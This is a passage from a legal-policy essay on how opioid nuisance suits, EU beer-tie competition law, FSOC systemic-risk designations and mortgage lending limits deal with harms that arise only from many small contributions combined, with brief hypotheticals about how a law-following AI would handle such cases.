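The Oklahoma trial judge had found that Johnson & Johnson misled doctors about the risks of opioids. The state's Supreme Court reversed because it thought nuisance was the wrong kind of claim. For a century, Oklahoma courts had applied nuisance statutes only to crimes and to damage or offensive activity affecting property. The justices also reasoned that a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it, and that nuisance liability might never end. They were also troubled that Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids, yet the trial judge had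 made it pay to abate a crisis to which every other manufacturer had contributed.

In San Francisco, Judge Charles Breyer found that Walgreens had substantially contributed to the city's opioid epidemic. Its pharmacies had failed to properly check hundreds of thousands of prescriptions that showed warning signs before filling them. Because a pharmacist sees the prescription and often the patient, it is easier to say which prescriptions the pharmacist should have refused. Walgreens settled before Breyer decided how much it owed.

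The Ohio case depended on the wording of a statute. A jury had found that three pharmacy chains helped to cause a nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties, and a federal judge ordered them to pay for abating it over 15 years. But Ohio's Product Liability Act replaces common-law claims about harm from products, and legislators had amended it to mention public nuisance. The counties argued that the act covers only claims for compensation, and that they were seeking abatement instead. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in December 2024. Its ruling settles the question in Ohio but has little bearing on states without such a statute.

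In Baltimore, the judge cut the jury's award by about four-fifths and refused the city's request for a further $5.2 billion to abate the crisis. The city had already secured about $400 million by settling with other companies before the trial.

The next important ruling will probably come from Pennsylvania's highest court, which agreed in October 2026 to decide whether Philadelphia can sue CVS and other pharmacies for public nuisance (Law360's *Pa. Justices To Hear Philly's Suit Over Opioid-Spurred Crime*).

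### Huntington and Cabell County

Huntington and Cabell County sued the three largest American drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, in 2017. The three companies control about 90% of the country's opioid distribution. The local governments sought roughly $2.5 billion for 15 years of treatment, prevention and related services.

After a trial with 70 witnesses, Judge David Faber ruled for the companies in July 2022. They had shipped 51.3 million opioid pills to pharmacies in the area between 2006 and 2014, but he concluded that there is "nothing unreasonable" about supplying drugs for legally written prescriptions (Insurance Journal, 2022). He attributed the volume to doctors acting in good faith. He also predicted that West Virginia's highest court would limit public nuisance to public property and shared resources, and warned that otherwise governments could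 sue the seller of any product with a known risk.

The Fourth Circuit asked the West Virginia court whether distributing a controlled substance could cause a public nuisance. In May 2025 that court declined to answer, because whether a nuisance exists depends on the facts and the parties still disputed some of them. Two of the five judges would have answered yes.

The Fourth Circuit then had to make its own prediction, and in October 2025 it reached the opposite conclusion from Faber. Keenan reasoned that West Virginia had always defined public nuisance broadly and had never excluded products. She also rejected Faber's view that the distributors only had to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market. She read the Controlled Substances Act as requiring them to examine each order for signs of diversion, since much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy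 is that corrupt. Faber had to reconsider whether the companies acted lawfully and whether they caused the harm, this time taking account of the repeated increases in pharmacies' limits. If he found a nuisance, he could make them pay to repair the damage as well as order them to stop.

Defence lawyers criticised the ruling. Alexander (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, objected that federal courts shouldn't create new claims under state law without guidance from the state's highest court. He also pointed to the Restatement (Third), a later work by the same institute, which describes public nuisance as ill-suited to harm from products. The first objection has some force, but the state's highest court had refused the Fourth Circuit's request for guidance, and rejecting the claim would also have required the Fourth Circuit to predict state law.

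The case went back to Faber, who ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes his finding that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing—drove the volume". Distributors received bulk orders and never saw individual prescriptions, and he found no competent evidence that illegal prescribing had brought the drugs in. He considered the plaintiffs' case to be essentially that the volume was unreasonable in itself. Their lawyer, Paul Farrell, had argued in May that Faber's earlier findings rested on the wrong standard. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

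Faber's answer is persuasive if the complaint is only about volume. Each bulk order combined many prescriptions, and a distributor that cut off a pharmacy because the county had received too many pills would also have cut off cancer patients. His answer is less persuasive about the orders that the companies' own systems flagged. The plaintiffs' difficulty with those orders was proving how many the companies should have stopped. A former DEA investigator offered six formulas for counting them, and Faber found none convincing at the first trial.

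### Settlements and suits against other industries

Companies have paid far more in settlements than courts have ordered them to pay. According to Claims Journal (2025), governments and investors filed more than 4,000 opioid lawsuits and recovered over $50 billion. The three distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion in a national settlement, but West Virginia's communities stayed out because they hoped for more (Carrier Management, 2025). The state government had separately settled with the distributors for $73 million (ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*). Huntington and Cabell County have so far won nothing from the distributors at trial.

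Settlements don't decide legal questions. A company facing thousands of suits may settle even if it expects to win most of them, because litigation is expensive and a few losses could be ruinous. The $50 billion in settlements is evidence that the companies took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that selling a lawful drug in large quantities is a public nuisance. Newsday found no decisive trend in the cases that had gone to trial.

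School districts have brought similar claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, arguing that compulsive use of social media harms students' mental health and leaves schools to deal with the consequences. A state judge in Los Angeles dismissed districts' suits in June 2024, but a federal judge in Oakland let most of the districts' nuisance claims continue that November. Both were early rulings on whether the districts could sue, and neither established that any company had caused a nuisance.

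Oil companies face comparable suits over climate change, which has far more contributors. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that at a Supreme Court hearing in October 2026, the justices worried about near-limitless litigation but had trouble distinguishing the climate suits from those over tobacco and opioids.

### Control, causation and shares

Courts that reject the opioid theory often say that the seller had no control over the drug after the sale. The mining companies didn't control the river either, but they were liable because they controlled what they put into it. A distributor likewise controls its own shipments. Control matters more for the remedy than for liability. A mine that stops discharging debris stops adding to the harm, whereas a distributor that stops shipping pills does little for people who are already addicted and may have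 moved on to heroin or fentanyl. This explains why governments asked for money, and why some judges thought their claims looked more like ordinary damages suits.

Causation is harder to establish for opioids than for mining debris, which moves downstream without anybody's decision, because a pill reaches an illegal user only after a doctor, a pharmacist and usually a patient have acted. Faber held in 2022 that these decisions broke the chain of causation between the distributors and the harm. Keenan replied that under West Virginia law, a later act doesn't excuse a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it. The distributors had access to data that could have identified unusual prescribers. In Cabell County, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for more than 40% of the opioid doses in a given year, and two of the largest prescribers eventually lost their medical licences.

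Those figures make the harm look less like an aggregate one. If a few doctors prescribed a large share of the pills, a distributor could have reduced the supply noticeably by questioning a small number of orders. The figures mainly support the plaintiffs' claims about suspicious orders, because a distributor that filled ordinary orders from careful pharmacies had much less reason to foresee misuse.

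West Virginia's definition of proximate cause creates another difficulty because it requires conduct "without which" the injury would not have happened, and a small contributor's conduct rarely meets that test. Keenan noted that an injury can have several proximate causes, but each must still contribute directly. Sawyer avoided the difficulty by considering the debris after it had mixed and asking whether a company was adding to it. The owner of the hundredth wheelbarrow is liable under Sawyer's approach but might escape liability under a literal reading of West Virginia's test.

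The parties also disagree about what a public right is. The Restatement distinguishes a right that everybody shares from a large number of individual rights. Pollution that deprives a hundred landowners along a stream of clean water isn't a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it may be one if it closes a public beach. The Oklahoma court thought that an opioid, like most products, mainly harms the individuals who use it, and that product liability law already covers them. Keenan answered that product liability compensates individual users, while nuisance lets a government act for the community, including people who never touched the drug. Her answer fits the facts in Huntington better. But almost any widespread private injury eventually burdens hospitals, schools and the police, so if such burdens are enough to show interference with a public right, the concept excludes very little.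 The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group, complains that lawyers are trying to turn public nuisance into a new form of mass tort.

Oklahoma's trial judge ordered a company with 3% of the market to fund a full year of the state's abatement plan by itself, which is hard to defend unless the harm is indivisible. A court could instead charge each company in proportion to its sales, but that would assume that a pill sold for a cancer patient did as much damage as one sold through a corrupt clinic. Charging each company for its share of suspicious orders would be fairer if those orders could be counted. Section 840E sets no fixed minimum contribution, so in theory even a single small pharmacy could be liable, though in practice governments sue companies large enough to pay.

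Suppose a law-following AI fills orders for a distributor, and a pharmacy that usually buys 10,000 opioid pills a month orders another 10,000. The AI would ship them even if it knew that the county already had far too many, because no regulation forbids the order and Faber's rulings suggest that a court wouldn't treat it as a nuisance. The Fourth Circuit's ruling might make a cautious AI less sure of that. If the pharmacy later placed its thousandth suspicious order, for 60,000 pills, the AI would report it and refuse to ship unless an investigation showed that the pills were unlikely to be diverted. It would have had to do the same with the first suspicious order, even though the total was still small.

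## Beer-supply contracts that are void only as part of a network

In the opioid cases, courts struggled to say how large a company's contribution had to be before it was liable. EU competition law has a rough figure for how large a contribution must be in a similar problem. A pub that promises to buy beer from only one brewery does little harm to other brewers, who can sell to other pubs. But if thousands of pubs make the same promise to established breweries, a new brewer may have hardly anyone left to sell to. Competition lawyers call this cumulative foreclosure.

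Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (Article 85 at the time of the early beer cases) prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition, whether on purpose or only in effect. Such an agreement is void unless its benefits outweigh the damage and are shared fairly with consumers.

In a beer-supply contract, the brewery typically lends the publican money or lets the pub on good terms, and gets predictable sales in return. Because of these benefits, courts don't treat such contracts as restrictive by nature and have to examine their effects.

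### A café in Esneux

In 1963 the Belgian brewery De Haecht lent money and equipment worth 52,000 francs to Wilkin and Janssen, who ran a café in Esneux. They promised to buy all their drinks from the brewery, including those for their own use. In 1966 the brewery found that they were buying elsewhere and sued. Wilkin and Janssen replied that the contract was void under European competition law, and a court in Liège asked the European Court of Justice whether to consider this contract alone or together with all the similar ones.

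According to figures from the brewery De Haecht in the European Court of Justice's *Sentenza della Corte del 12 dicembre 1967* (1967), Belgium had 282 breweries, and contracts of this kind tied about half of the country's 65,426 outlets. De Haecht's own tied sales were only about 1.5% of Belgian production, so it wanted the court to consider its contract in isolation. The café owners answered that every brewery contributed to a combined result. They also cited a Belgian parliamentary report that described such contracts as protection from "too strong" German and Dutch competition.

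The judges agreed with the café owners about the method. They reasoned that it would be pointless to prohibit agreements because of their effects and then examine those effects apart from the market in which they occur. According to an English summary, *S A Brasserie de Haecht v Consorts Wilkin-Janssen*, a contract "cannot be examined in isolation from its economic and legal context". But the other contracts were only one factor among several, and the Liège court still had to decide whether this one was void.

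One objection is that a café owner can't know what thousands of others have signed, and that a contract might become void, or stop being void, as other brewers sign up pubs or release them. In his advice to the court, *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*, Roemer (1967) took this seriously but thought it manageable, because the parties need only a rough idea of the combined effect and large producers research their markets anyway. A worried brewer could also ask the European Commission for an exemption. He expected the Commission to deal with the most harmful contracts first, so small breweries and cafés would have the least to fear. Firms no longer apply to the Commission for exemptions and have to assess their own contracts, so part of that reassurance no longer holds.

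### The two-step test

The European Court of Justice turned this approach into a test in *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991). Delimitis had rented a pub in Frankfurt from the brewery Henninger, on condition that he bought at least 132 hectolitres of its beer a year. When he left at the end of 1986, Henninger kept 6,032 marks of his deposit for unpaid rent, a penalty for buying too little beer and other costs. He sued to get the money back, arguing that the contract was void. The Commission had estimated that about 60% of German outlets were tied to a supplier.

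Under the test, a beer contract is prohibited only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is difficult for competitors to enter the market or expand in it, given all the similar contracts and other circumstances.
- The contracts of the brewery in question contribute significantly to closing the market.

For the first condition, a court compares the number of tied and free pubs, and considers how long the ties last and how much beer they cover. It also asks whether a newcomer could enter the market despite the ties, for example by opening pubs, buying an established brewery with its outlets, or selling through independent wholesalers. The relevant market was beer sold in pubs and restaurants across the country, so supermarket sales didn't count. If newcomers can enter, none of the contracts is prohibited for its cumulative effect, however many there are.

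The second condition determines whether the harm can be attributed to a particular brewery, based on its market share, the proportion of outlets it ties and the length of its contracts. A small brewery that ties pubs for many years may contribute as much to the harm as a stronger one that regularly releases them.

A pub's beer-supply contract can be void because the supplier has tied thousands of other pubs to similar contracts, even if the pub sells only a tiny fraction of the country's beer. An identical contract between a neighbouring pub and a small brewery is valid. The same reasoning could apply to AI providers with many small customers.

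Only the prohibited clauses are void, unless the rest of the contract can't work without them. A publican might be free to buy other beer but still owe rent. In *Courage v Crehan* (2001), the European Court of Justice held that a publican whose contract is unlawful only because it belongs to a network can claim damages from the supplier, because the publican doesn't bear significant responsibility for the breach. Bernard Crehan, who ran the English pub in the case, still lost in the House of Lords in 2006 because the trial judge had found that newcomers could enter the British market.

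Delimitis's contract allowed him to buy beer from other member states. The court held that the prohibition does not apply to a contract with such a clause if the clause gives foreign suppliers a real chance to sell to the pub. A high minimum purchase requirement can make the permission useless, because a publican who must buy nearly all his beer from one brewery has little reason to buy from abroad.

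### Contracts that are easy to leave

The European Court of Justice's *Neste Markkinointi* (2000) concerned Yötuuli, a Finnish company that had agreed to buy fuel from only one supplier, which later became part of Neste. After the first ten years, Yötuuli could end the contract on one year's notice. In June 1998 it gave about a week's notice. When Neste claimed compensation, Yötuuli argued that the contract had always been void.

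Neste supplied 573 of Finland's 1,799 service stations, and its contracts as a whole contributed significantly to closing the market. Only 27 of those stations could leave their contracts on a year's notice, and the court held that these 27 contracts were valid. A service station normally sells one brand of fuel anyway, so a promise to sell only that brand changes little. The length of the commitment keeps competitors out, and a year is a reasonable time for a station to change its supplier and its signs.

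The Commission had objected that dividing one supplier's network in this way was arbitrary. The judges replied that the division was exceptional and rested on an objective feature of the market. Their ruling covers a case in which contracts that are easy to leave are a very small part of the network. If nearly all of a supplier's contracts were easy to leave, the market would probably be easier to enter.

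A right to end a contract may matter little if customers rarely use it. In *Langnese Iglo GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, a 1995 case about ice cream, shops could end their contracts on six months' notice, but the contracts lasted about two and a half years on average. The lower EU court held that the contracts were prohibited.

### The 30% and 5% thresholds

The Commission's De Minimis Notice, which explains when the Commission regards an agreement as too minor to restrict competition, sets numerical thresholds for both steps. The Commission considers cumulative foreclosure unlikely if parallel networks cover less than 30% of the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements* (2014). Above that level, a supplier with a market share of no more than 5% generally doesn't contribute significantly to foreclosure. A firm can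 exceed its limit by up to two percentage points for two years without losing this protection. Without a cumulative effect, the limit for agreements between firms that don't compete is 15%, so the presence of other networks cuts it by two-thirds.

The notice dates from 2014 and still appears to be in force. The Academy of European Law, ERA (2026), included it among the legal texts for a March 2026 training course, and the Commission's timetable for rule changes from 2024 to 2029, *Antitrust* (2026), contains no revision of it.

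The notice doesn't bind member states, but the European Court of Justice has reached similar results without it. Its *Order of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 4 December 2014* concerned a fuel supplier with a market share below 3%, while three others together had about 70%. The court ruled that the small supplier's long exclusive contract was not prohibited, provided that its length wasn't manifestly excessive by that market's standards.

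A contract that fails the two-step test may still be lawful under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022), which exempts many supply agreements until 31 May 2034. To qualify, the supplier and the buyer must each have no more than 30% of their market, and a promise not to buy from competitors may last no more than five years. If the supplier owns the pub, the promise may last as long as the publican stays there. The European Commission can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, or remove it from a whole market if similar networks cover more than 50% of that market. For brewers with shares between 5% and 30%, the network may therefore matter only after an authority has taken away the exemption.

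Suppose a country has 10,000 pubs that each sell the same amount of beer. Three brewers tie pubs for ten years, the usual length there, and no other brewer ties any. The publicans own their premises, and newcomers find it hard to open new pubs. The brewers' names and the figures are invented.

| Brewer | Share of beer sold in pubs | Pubs tied | A pub's ten-year promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 34% | 3,000 | Probably void |
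| Birch | 12% | 1,000 | Probably void |
| Cedar | 3% | 250 | Probably valid |

The three networks cover 4,250 pubs, or 42.5% of the market, so cumulative foreclosure is possible. Cedar's share is below 5% and its contracts are no longer than usual. Alder and Birch are well above 5%, though they could try to prove that the benefits of their contracts outweigh the damage. Birch could also use the exemption if it shortened its contracts to five years, but Alder's share is too large to qualify.

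If Alder releases 1,500 of its pubs, the networks will cover only 27.5% of the market, and Birch's contracts will probably become lawful even though Birch has changed nothing.

The 5% threshold has a serious gap. If 25 brewers each had 4% of the market and tied every pub they supplied, a newcomer would have no pub to sell to, yet each brewer would be below the threshold. This is plausible, given how many breweries Belgium had in 1967. A court could still find some of the contracts far too long, but if all the brewers used contracts of ordinary length, the test would probably catch none of them. The test works best when a few large suppliers cause much of the harm.

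### Service stations and serial acquisitions in the United States

The café owners in Esneux had cited an American precedent, *Standard Oil Co. of California v. United States* (1949). The US Supreme Court struck down Standard's exclusive contracts with 5,937 independent service stations, although these accounted for only 6.7% of petrol sales in the western states. The Court took into account that Standard's main competitors used similar contracts. In *Tampa Electric* (1961) it called for a fuller study of the market, which has made exclusive contracts harder to challenge. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US federal competition agencies may also examine a whole series of acquisitions when one firm buys many small competitors, even if no single purchase would matter. The guidelines don't bind courts. Andrew Ferguson, whom Donald Trump chose to chair the Federal Trade Commission, kept them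 in effect in February 2025. Responsibility is easier to assign for serial acquisitions than for beer contracts, because the same buyer made all the purchases.

Suppose a publican asks a law-following AI to sign a ten-year exclusive contract with Alder. If the AI knew how many pubs Alder and its competitors had tied, it would have a legal reason to refuse the promise of exclusivity, though it could accept the accompanying loan. If it knew only the pub's own accounts, it would probably see nothing wrong and sign. The AI would make the same promise to Cedar even if brewers as small as Cedar had already tied every other pub in the country.

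## Designating a financial firm as a risk to the whole system

The EU's test for beer contracts works best against a few large suppliers, and section 113 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is designed for large firms. It lets regulators put a company under stricter supervision if its collapse could damage the whole financial system, even if it has broken no law. Congress passed the Act after the crisis of 2008, in which some of the most dangerous firms weren't banks and so escaped the Federal Reserve's supervision. The insurer AIG, for example, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. When it ran out of money, the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

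### Two tests and three channels

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) decides which firms to designate. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members run other financial regulators. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members in office, including the Secretary's. The Council sets out the legal test in the Federal Register (2026). It must find that at least one of these could threaten US financial stability:

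- material financial distress at the company;
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities.

Section 113 also requires the Council to consider ten factors, which Justia's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011) reproduces. They include how much the company borrows, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely another regulator already supervises it. The Council may add other risk-related factors it considers appropriate.

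FSOC looks for three channels through which one firm's distress could spread:

- Exposure: the firm's creditors, customers and investors lose money, and some of them get into trouble too.
- Asset liquidation: the firm sells assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices and hurts others that hold similar assets.
- Critical function: the firm stops providing a service that customers can't quickly get elsewhere.

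Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can demand reports under oath from a designated company, examine it, and take enforcement action against it as if it were a bank's parent company. The Fed also sets standards for the company's capital, liquidity and risk management, and the company must plan for its own orderly bankruptcy.

The Council has designated only four such companies. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists them as AIG and GE Capital (both July 2013) and the insurers Prudential (September 2013) and MetLife (December 2014).

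### MetLife in court

FSOC told MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in July 2013 that it was considering a designation, and voted for one 17 months later. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Final Determination Regarding MetLife, Inc* (2014) relies mainly on two ways that distress at the company could spread. One was exposure, because large financial firms had bought MetLife's investment products and would lose money if it failed. The other was asset liquidation, because MetLife might have to sell assets quickly and at falling prices if policyholders rushed to cash in their policies. According to Colodny Fass' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Names MetLife for Consolidated Supervision*, FSOC explained that a designation doesn't mean that a company is likely to experience distress.

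Two members dissented, including Roy Woodall, who held the seat reserved for an insurance expert. MetLife quoted him in its court brief as calling the analysis of asset sales a set of "implausible, contrived scenarios". He would have preferred the Council to examine the activities that worried it rather than the one company.

Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal trial court in Washington, set aside MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she found the Council hadn't followed its own guidelines. In 2012 the Council had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and studied the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its policy only if it acknowledges the change and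 explains it. Collyer also objected that the Council had added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating how much they would lose.

Her remaining reason was that the Council had refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. The Council argued that the Act didn't expressly require it to. But in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that the Environmental Protection Agency must consider cost before finding it "appropriate" to regulate power plants. Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate" when it refers to additional risk-related factors. Collyer reasoned that cost was such a factor because the expense of supervision, if heavy enough, could itself weaken the company.

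Her point about the guidelines is more persuasive, but the Council could solve that problem by rewriting them. Her point about cost relies on one word in a catch-all clause at the end of a list that doesn't include cost. If she is right about cost, though, the Council can't get around that objection by changing its guidance.

No higher court has settled the matter. The government appealed, but after Donald Trump became president the case was put on hold while the Treasury reviewed the designation process. The government dropped the appeal in January 2018. Collyer's ruling freed MetLife from its designation but doesn't bind other judges.

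### How the other three designations ended

GE Capital had already left the list in 2016, after selling many of its businesses. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew cited the decision to remove it as proof that designation is a "two-way process" (U.S. Treasury). The company had other reasons to shrink, but defenders of designation hope it will work roughly this way, with firms that dislike the extra supervision escaping it by becoming less dangerous.

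The Council released AIG in September 2017, over the objections of the heads of the deposit insurer, the consumer protection bureau and the housing finance agency (Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI designation falls* (2017)). AIG, too, was much smaller than in 2008. Prudential, the last of the four, had grown since its designation, but the regulators' assessment of it had changed more, and the Council released it in October 2018. National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* quotes Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who credited a detailed analysis showing no significant risk that Prudential could threaten financial stability.

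No company is now designated under section 113, and the Council hasn't designated one since MetLife. It has designated eight clearing houses and payment systems under a separate part of the Act.

### Two hundred funds with the same bonds

Designation works only if one firm is large enough to threaten the whole system by itself. Take an invented example in which 200 investment funds each own $5 billion of the same kind of bond, bought with $0.5 billion of their own money and $4.5 billion of borrowed money. Their lenders limit each fund's assets to ten times its own money.

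If bond prices fall by 2%, each fund loses $0.1 billion and has $0.4 billion of its own money left. It is then allowed to hold only $4 billion of bonds, so it must sell $0.9 billion of its remaining $4.9 billion. The market could easily absorb one such sale, but all 200 funds together must sell $180 billion, which would push prices down further and force more sales.

A single firm holding all $1 trillion of these bonds would be an obvious candidate for designation, but none of the 200 funds is, because the Council has to find that the particular company could threaten the system. Even if the Council designated one fund, the other 199 would still have to sell $179.1 billion.

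A rule about the activity would work much better. If every fund had to pay for at least a fifth of its bonds with its own money, each would start with $1 billion of its own and still have $0.9 billion after prices fell. Its assets would then be about 5.4 times its own money, so it wouldn't have to sell anything. Each fund would only have to check its own accounts. Some countries limit individual home loans on the same principle.

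An activity rule also applies equally to competitors. Under designation, an insurer has to pay for supervision that a slightly smaller rival avoids, and customers may move to the rival, shifting the risk there.

But the Council can't write such a rule itself. Under section 120 of the Act, it may recommend one to the agency that regulates the firms, which must either adopt it or explain in writing why not. In 2012, after the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to agree on reforms to money market funds, the Council proposed recommendations. Many investors treat these funds like bank accounts and may all try to withdraw their money at once. The Commission adopted some reforms in 2014. If no agency regulates the activity, the Council can only ask Congress for legislation. Many small firms outside every regulator's authority could therefore create a serious risk that the Council can't address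 by designating firms or recommending rules to an agency.

### Guidance from 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 the Council has twice changed its position on which method to try first. In FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2019), adopted during Trump's first presidency, it committed to starting with activities and considering single companies only in rare instances. Under Joe Biden it dropped that order in guidance published in the Federal Register (2023), so that it could respond to a threat from any source. In March 2026, under Trump again, it voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach.

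| | 2023 guidance and framework | 2019 guidance and 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Whichever method suits the risk | Activities, then a company if that isn't enough |
| Compare costs and benefits? | Not required | Required |
| Assess how likely distress is? | Not required | Required |
| Meaning of a "threat" | Could substantially impair the system's ability to support economic activity | Could impair finance enough to do severe damage to the economy |

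The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed assessments of cost and likelihood are consistent with Collyer's ruling. When the Council dropped both assessments in 2023, Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) warned that the lack of a cost-benefit analysis might come up in future litigation.

Under new provisions in the 2026 proposal, the Council could ask an agency in writing what it plans to do about a risk and expect a detailed reply by a deadline. A company under review would also get a chance to fix the problem before being designated. It would generally have 180 days to do so, according to Lofchie's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

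The Council would also count obstacles to economic growth, including unduly burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced this wider view in a letter in December 2025 (ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025)). A weak economy makes loans harder to repay. But a limit on borrowing meant to prevent a crisis usually reduces growth somewhat in good years, so the Council might end up treating a safeguard as a risk.

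The proposal isn't final. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting reports that staff presented the public comments and that the Council would keep working on the text. In September the Council approved a budget and minutes, but Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore appears to remain in force, though the current Council seems unlikely to use it to designate any firm.

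### Waiting for signs of distress

Critics think that regulating a single named company requires better evidence than the Council offered against MetLife. Macey (2015), a law professor at Yale, complained to Congress that the Council had refused to consider whether its scenarios were remotely likely. Almost any large firm looks dangerous if one assumes it has collapsed. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the 2026 proposal and supports a bill that would make the Council consider other kinds of regulation first (*FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026)).

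Defenders reply that once a firm's distress looks likely, it is too late to build up its capital. AIG still had a high credit rating days before its rescue. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three campaign groups argue that the 2026 proposal would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the system. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) names insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms as the companies at issue.

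The two sides find it hard to agree because the value of designation depends on how likely the firm is to fail. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $2 trillion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $500 million a year. If the firm would otherwise fail once in 500 years, designation prevents an average of $2 billion of damage a year and is well worth the cost. If it would otherwise fail once in 5,000 years, designation prevents an average of only $200 million a year, which is less than it costs. Nobody has enough experience of failing insurance giants to know which failure rate is closer to the truth.

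Critics are right that the likelihood of distress matters, since the Council can't otherwise tell a useful designation from a wasteful one. But requiring a precise estimate would rule out nearly every designation. The 2026 proposal partly accepts this. The Council would try to quantify the likelihood of distress, assuming a weak economy and a financial industry already under stress, but it wouldn't have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because failures are hard to predict. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how the Council treats risks it can't quantify.

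Suppose a law-following AI trades bonds for a designated insurer. The AI would refuse an order that took the insurer below the liquidity the Federal Reserve required. Designation changes the insurer's duties, but it doesn't make an ordinary sale of bonds unlawful. If prices fell and the insurer told the AI to sell $900 million of bonds, the AI would do so as long as the sale kept the insurer within its limits, even if the AI could see that 199 other firms were about to do the same.

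## Mortgage limits that make one loan depend on all the others

With the 200 bond funds, a rule about borrowing worked better than singling out one fund. Many countries have a rule of this kind for home loans. These rules are called macroprudential because they protect the financial system as a whole rather than a single bank or borrower. The simplest version applies to each loan separately. In other versions, whether a lender may make a loan depends on how many similar loans that lender, or all lenders in the country, have already made.

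### How sound loans become dangerous together

A careful lender checks whether the borrower can repay and whether the home would cover the debt if she couldn't. A loan can pass both checks and still add to the combined risk from many loans, which neither check measures.

Part of the danger comes from house prices. Suppose two couples bid for the same house and each can borrow £200,000. If banks become willing to lend each couple £250,000, the house will probably sell for more, because both couples can bid more for it. The higher price then makes the house next door look like good security for a larger loan. When prices fall, houses look like weaker security, so banks lend less and prices fall further.

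Borrowers also share risks. Most British borrowers fix their interest rate for a few years and then refinance at whatever the rate is then. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026), about 7 million of the country's roughly 9 million owner-occupier mortgages will refinance between June 2026 and December 2029. Payments could rise on 6.5 million of them, typically by about £100 a month. One household can usually absorb that, but if 6.5 million households each paid £100 more, they would have £650 million a month less to spend on other things.

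That lost spending can do damage even if every borrower keeps paying. A family that owes five times its income may cancel its holiday and stop eating out to pay the mortgage, and the bank loses nothing. If a million families do this in the same year, restaurants and travel firms lay off staff, some of whom have mortgages too. A bank has little reason to consider this when it approves a loan, because most of the loss falls on other people.

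The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, recommended a limit on large mortgages in June 2014 to address this problem. The Bank's *High loan to income lending* (2026) explains that the committee wanted to prevent households from building up so much debt that a shock would force large cuts in consumption.

### Three designs

A hard cap forbids every loan above a certain size. In the Netherlands, for example, a mortgage normally can't exceed the value of the home. As with farm quotas, legislators set the limit because of the total, here total lending, but a loan officer can apply it knowing only the details of the loan in front of him. However, a hard cap treats a junior doctor whose salary will soon double the same as somebody whose income will never rise.

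If the cap allows some exceptions, a lender can still lend to the doctor. Each lender may exceed the cap on a fixed percentage of its new lending, and it chooses which borrowers receive the exceptions. The UK used this design from 2014 to 2025, and Ireland and New Zealand adopted versions of it.

| Rule | Loans that count as high | Permitted share for each lender |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2014 to 2025 | 4.5 times income or more | 15% of loans, by number |
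| Ireland, from 2023: first-time buyers | Above 4 times income or 90% of the home's value | 15%, by value |
| Ireland, from 2023: later buyers | Above 3.5 times income or 90% of the home's value | 15%, by value |
| Ireland, from 2023: landlords | Above 70% of the property's value | 10%, by value |
| New Zealand, from 2024: owner-occupiers | Total debt above 6 times income | 20%, by value |
| New Zealand, from 2024: landlords | Total debt above 7 times income | 20%, by value |

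The details of these limits affect lenders' incentives. The UK counts the number of loans, so a mortgage of £600,000 uses the same amount of the allowance as one of £150,000. Ireland's limit on loans relative to the home's value mainly protects the bank, which can recover more of its money if it has to sell the home. Its limit relative to income does more to prevent later cuts in spending. New Zealand includes the borrower's other debts, such as student loans and credit cards, and exempts loans for newly built homes to avoid discouraging construction.

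The remaining design limits the share of high loans across the whole market but lets individual lenders exceed that share. The UK began moving to this design in July 2025.

### The 151st loan

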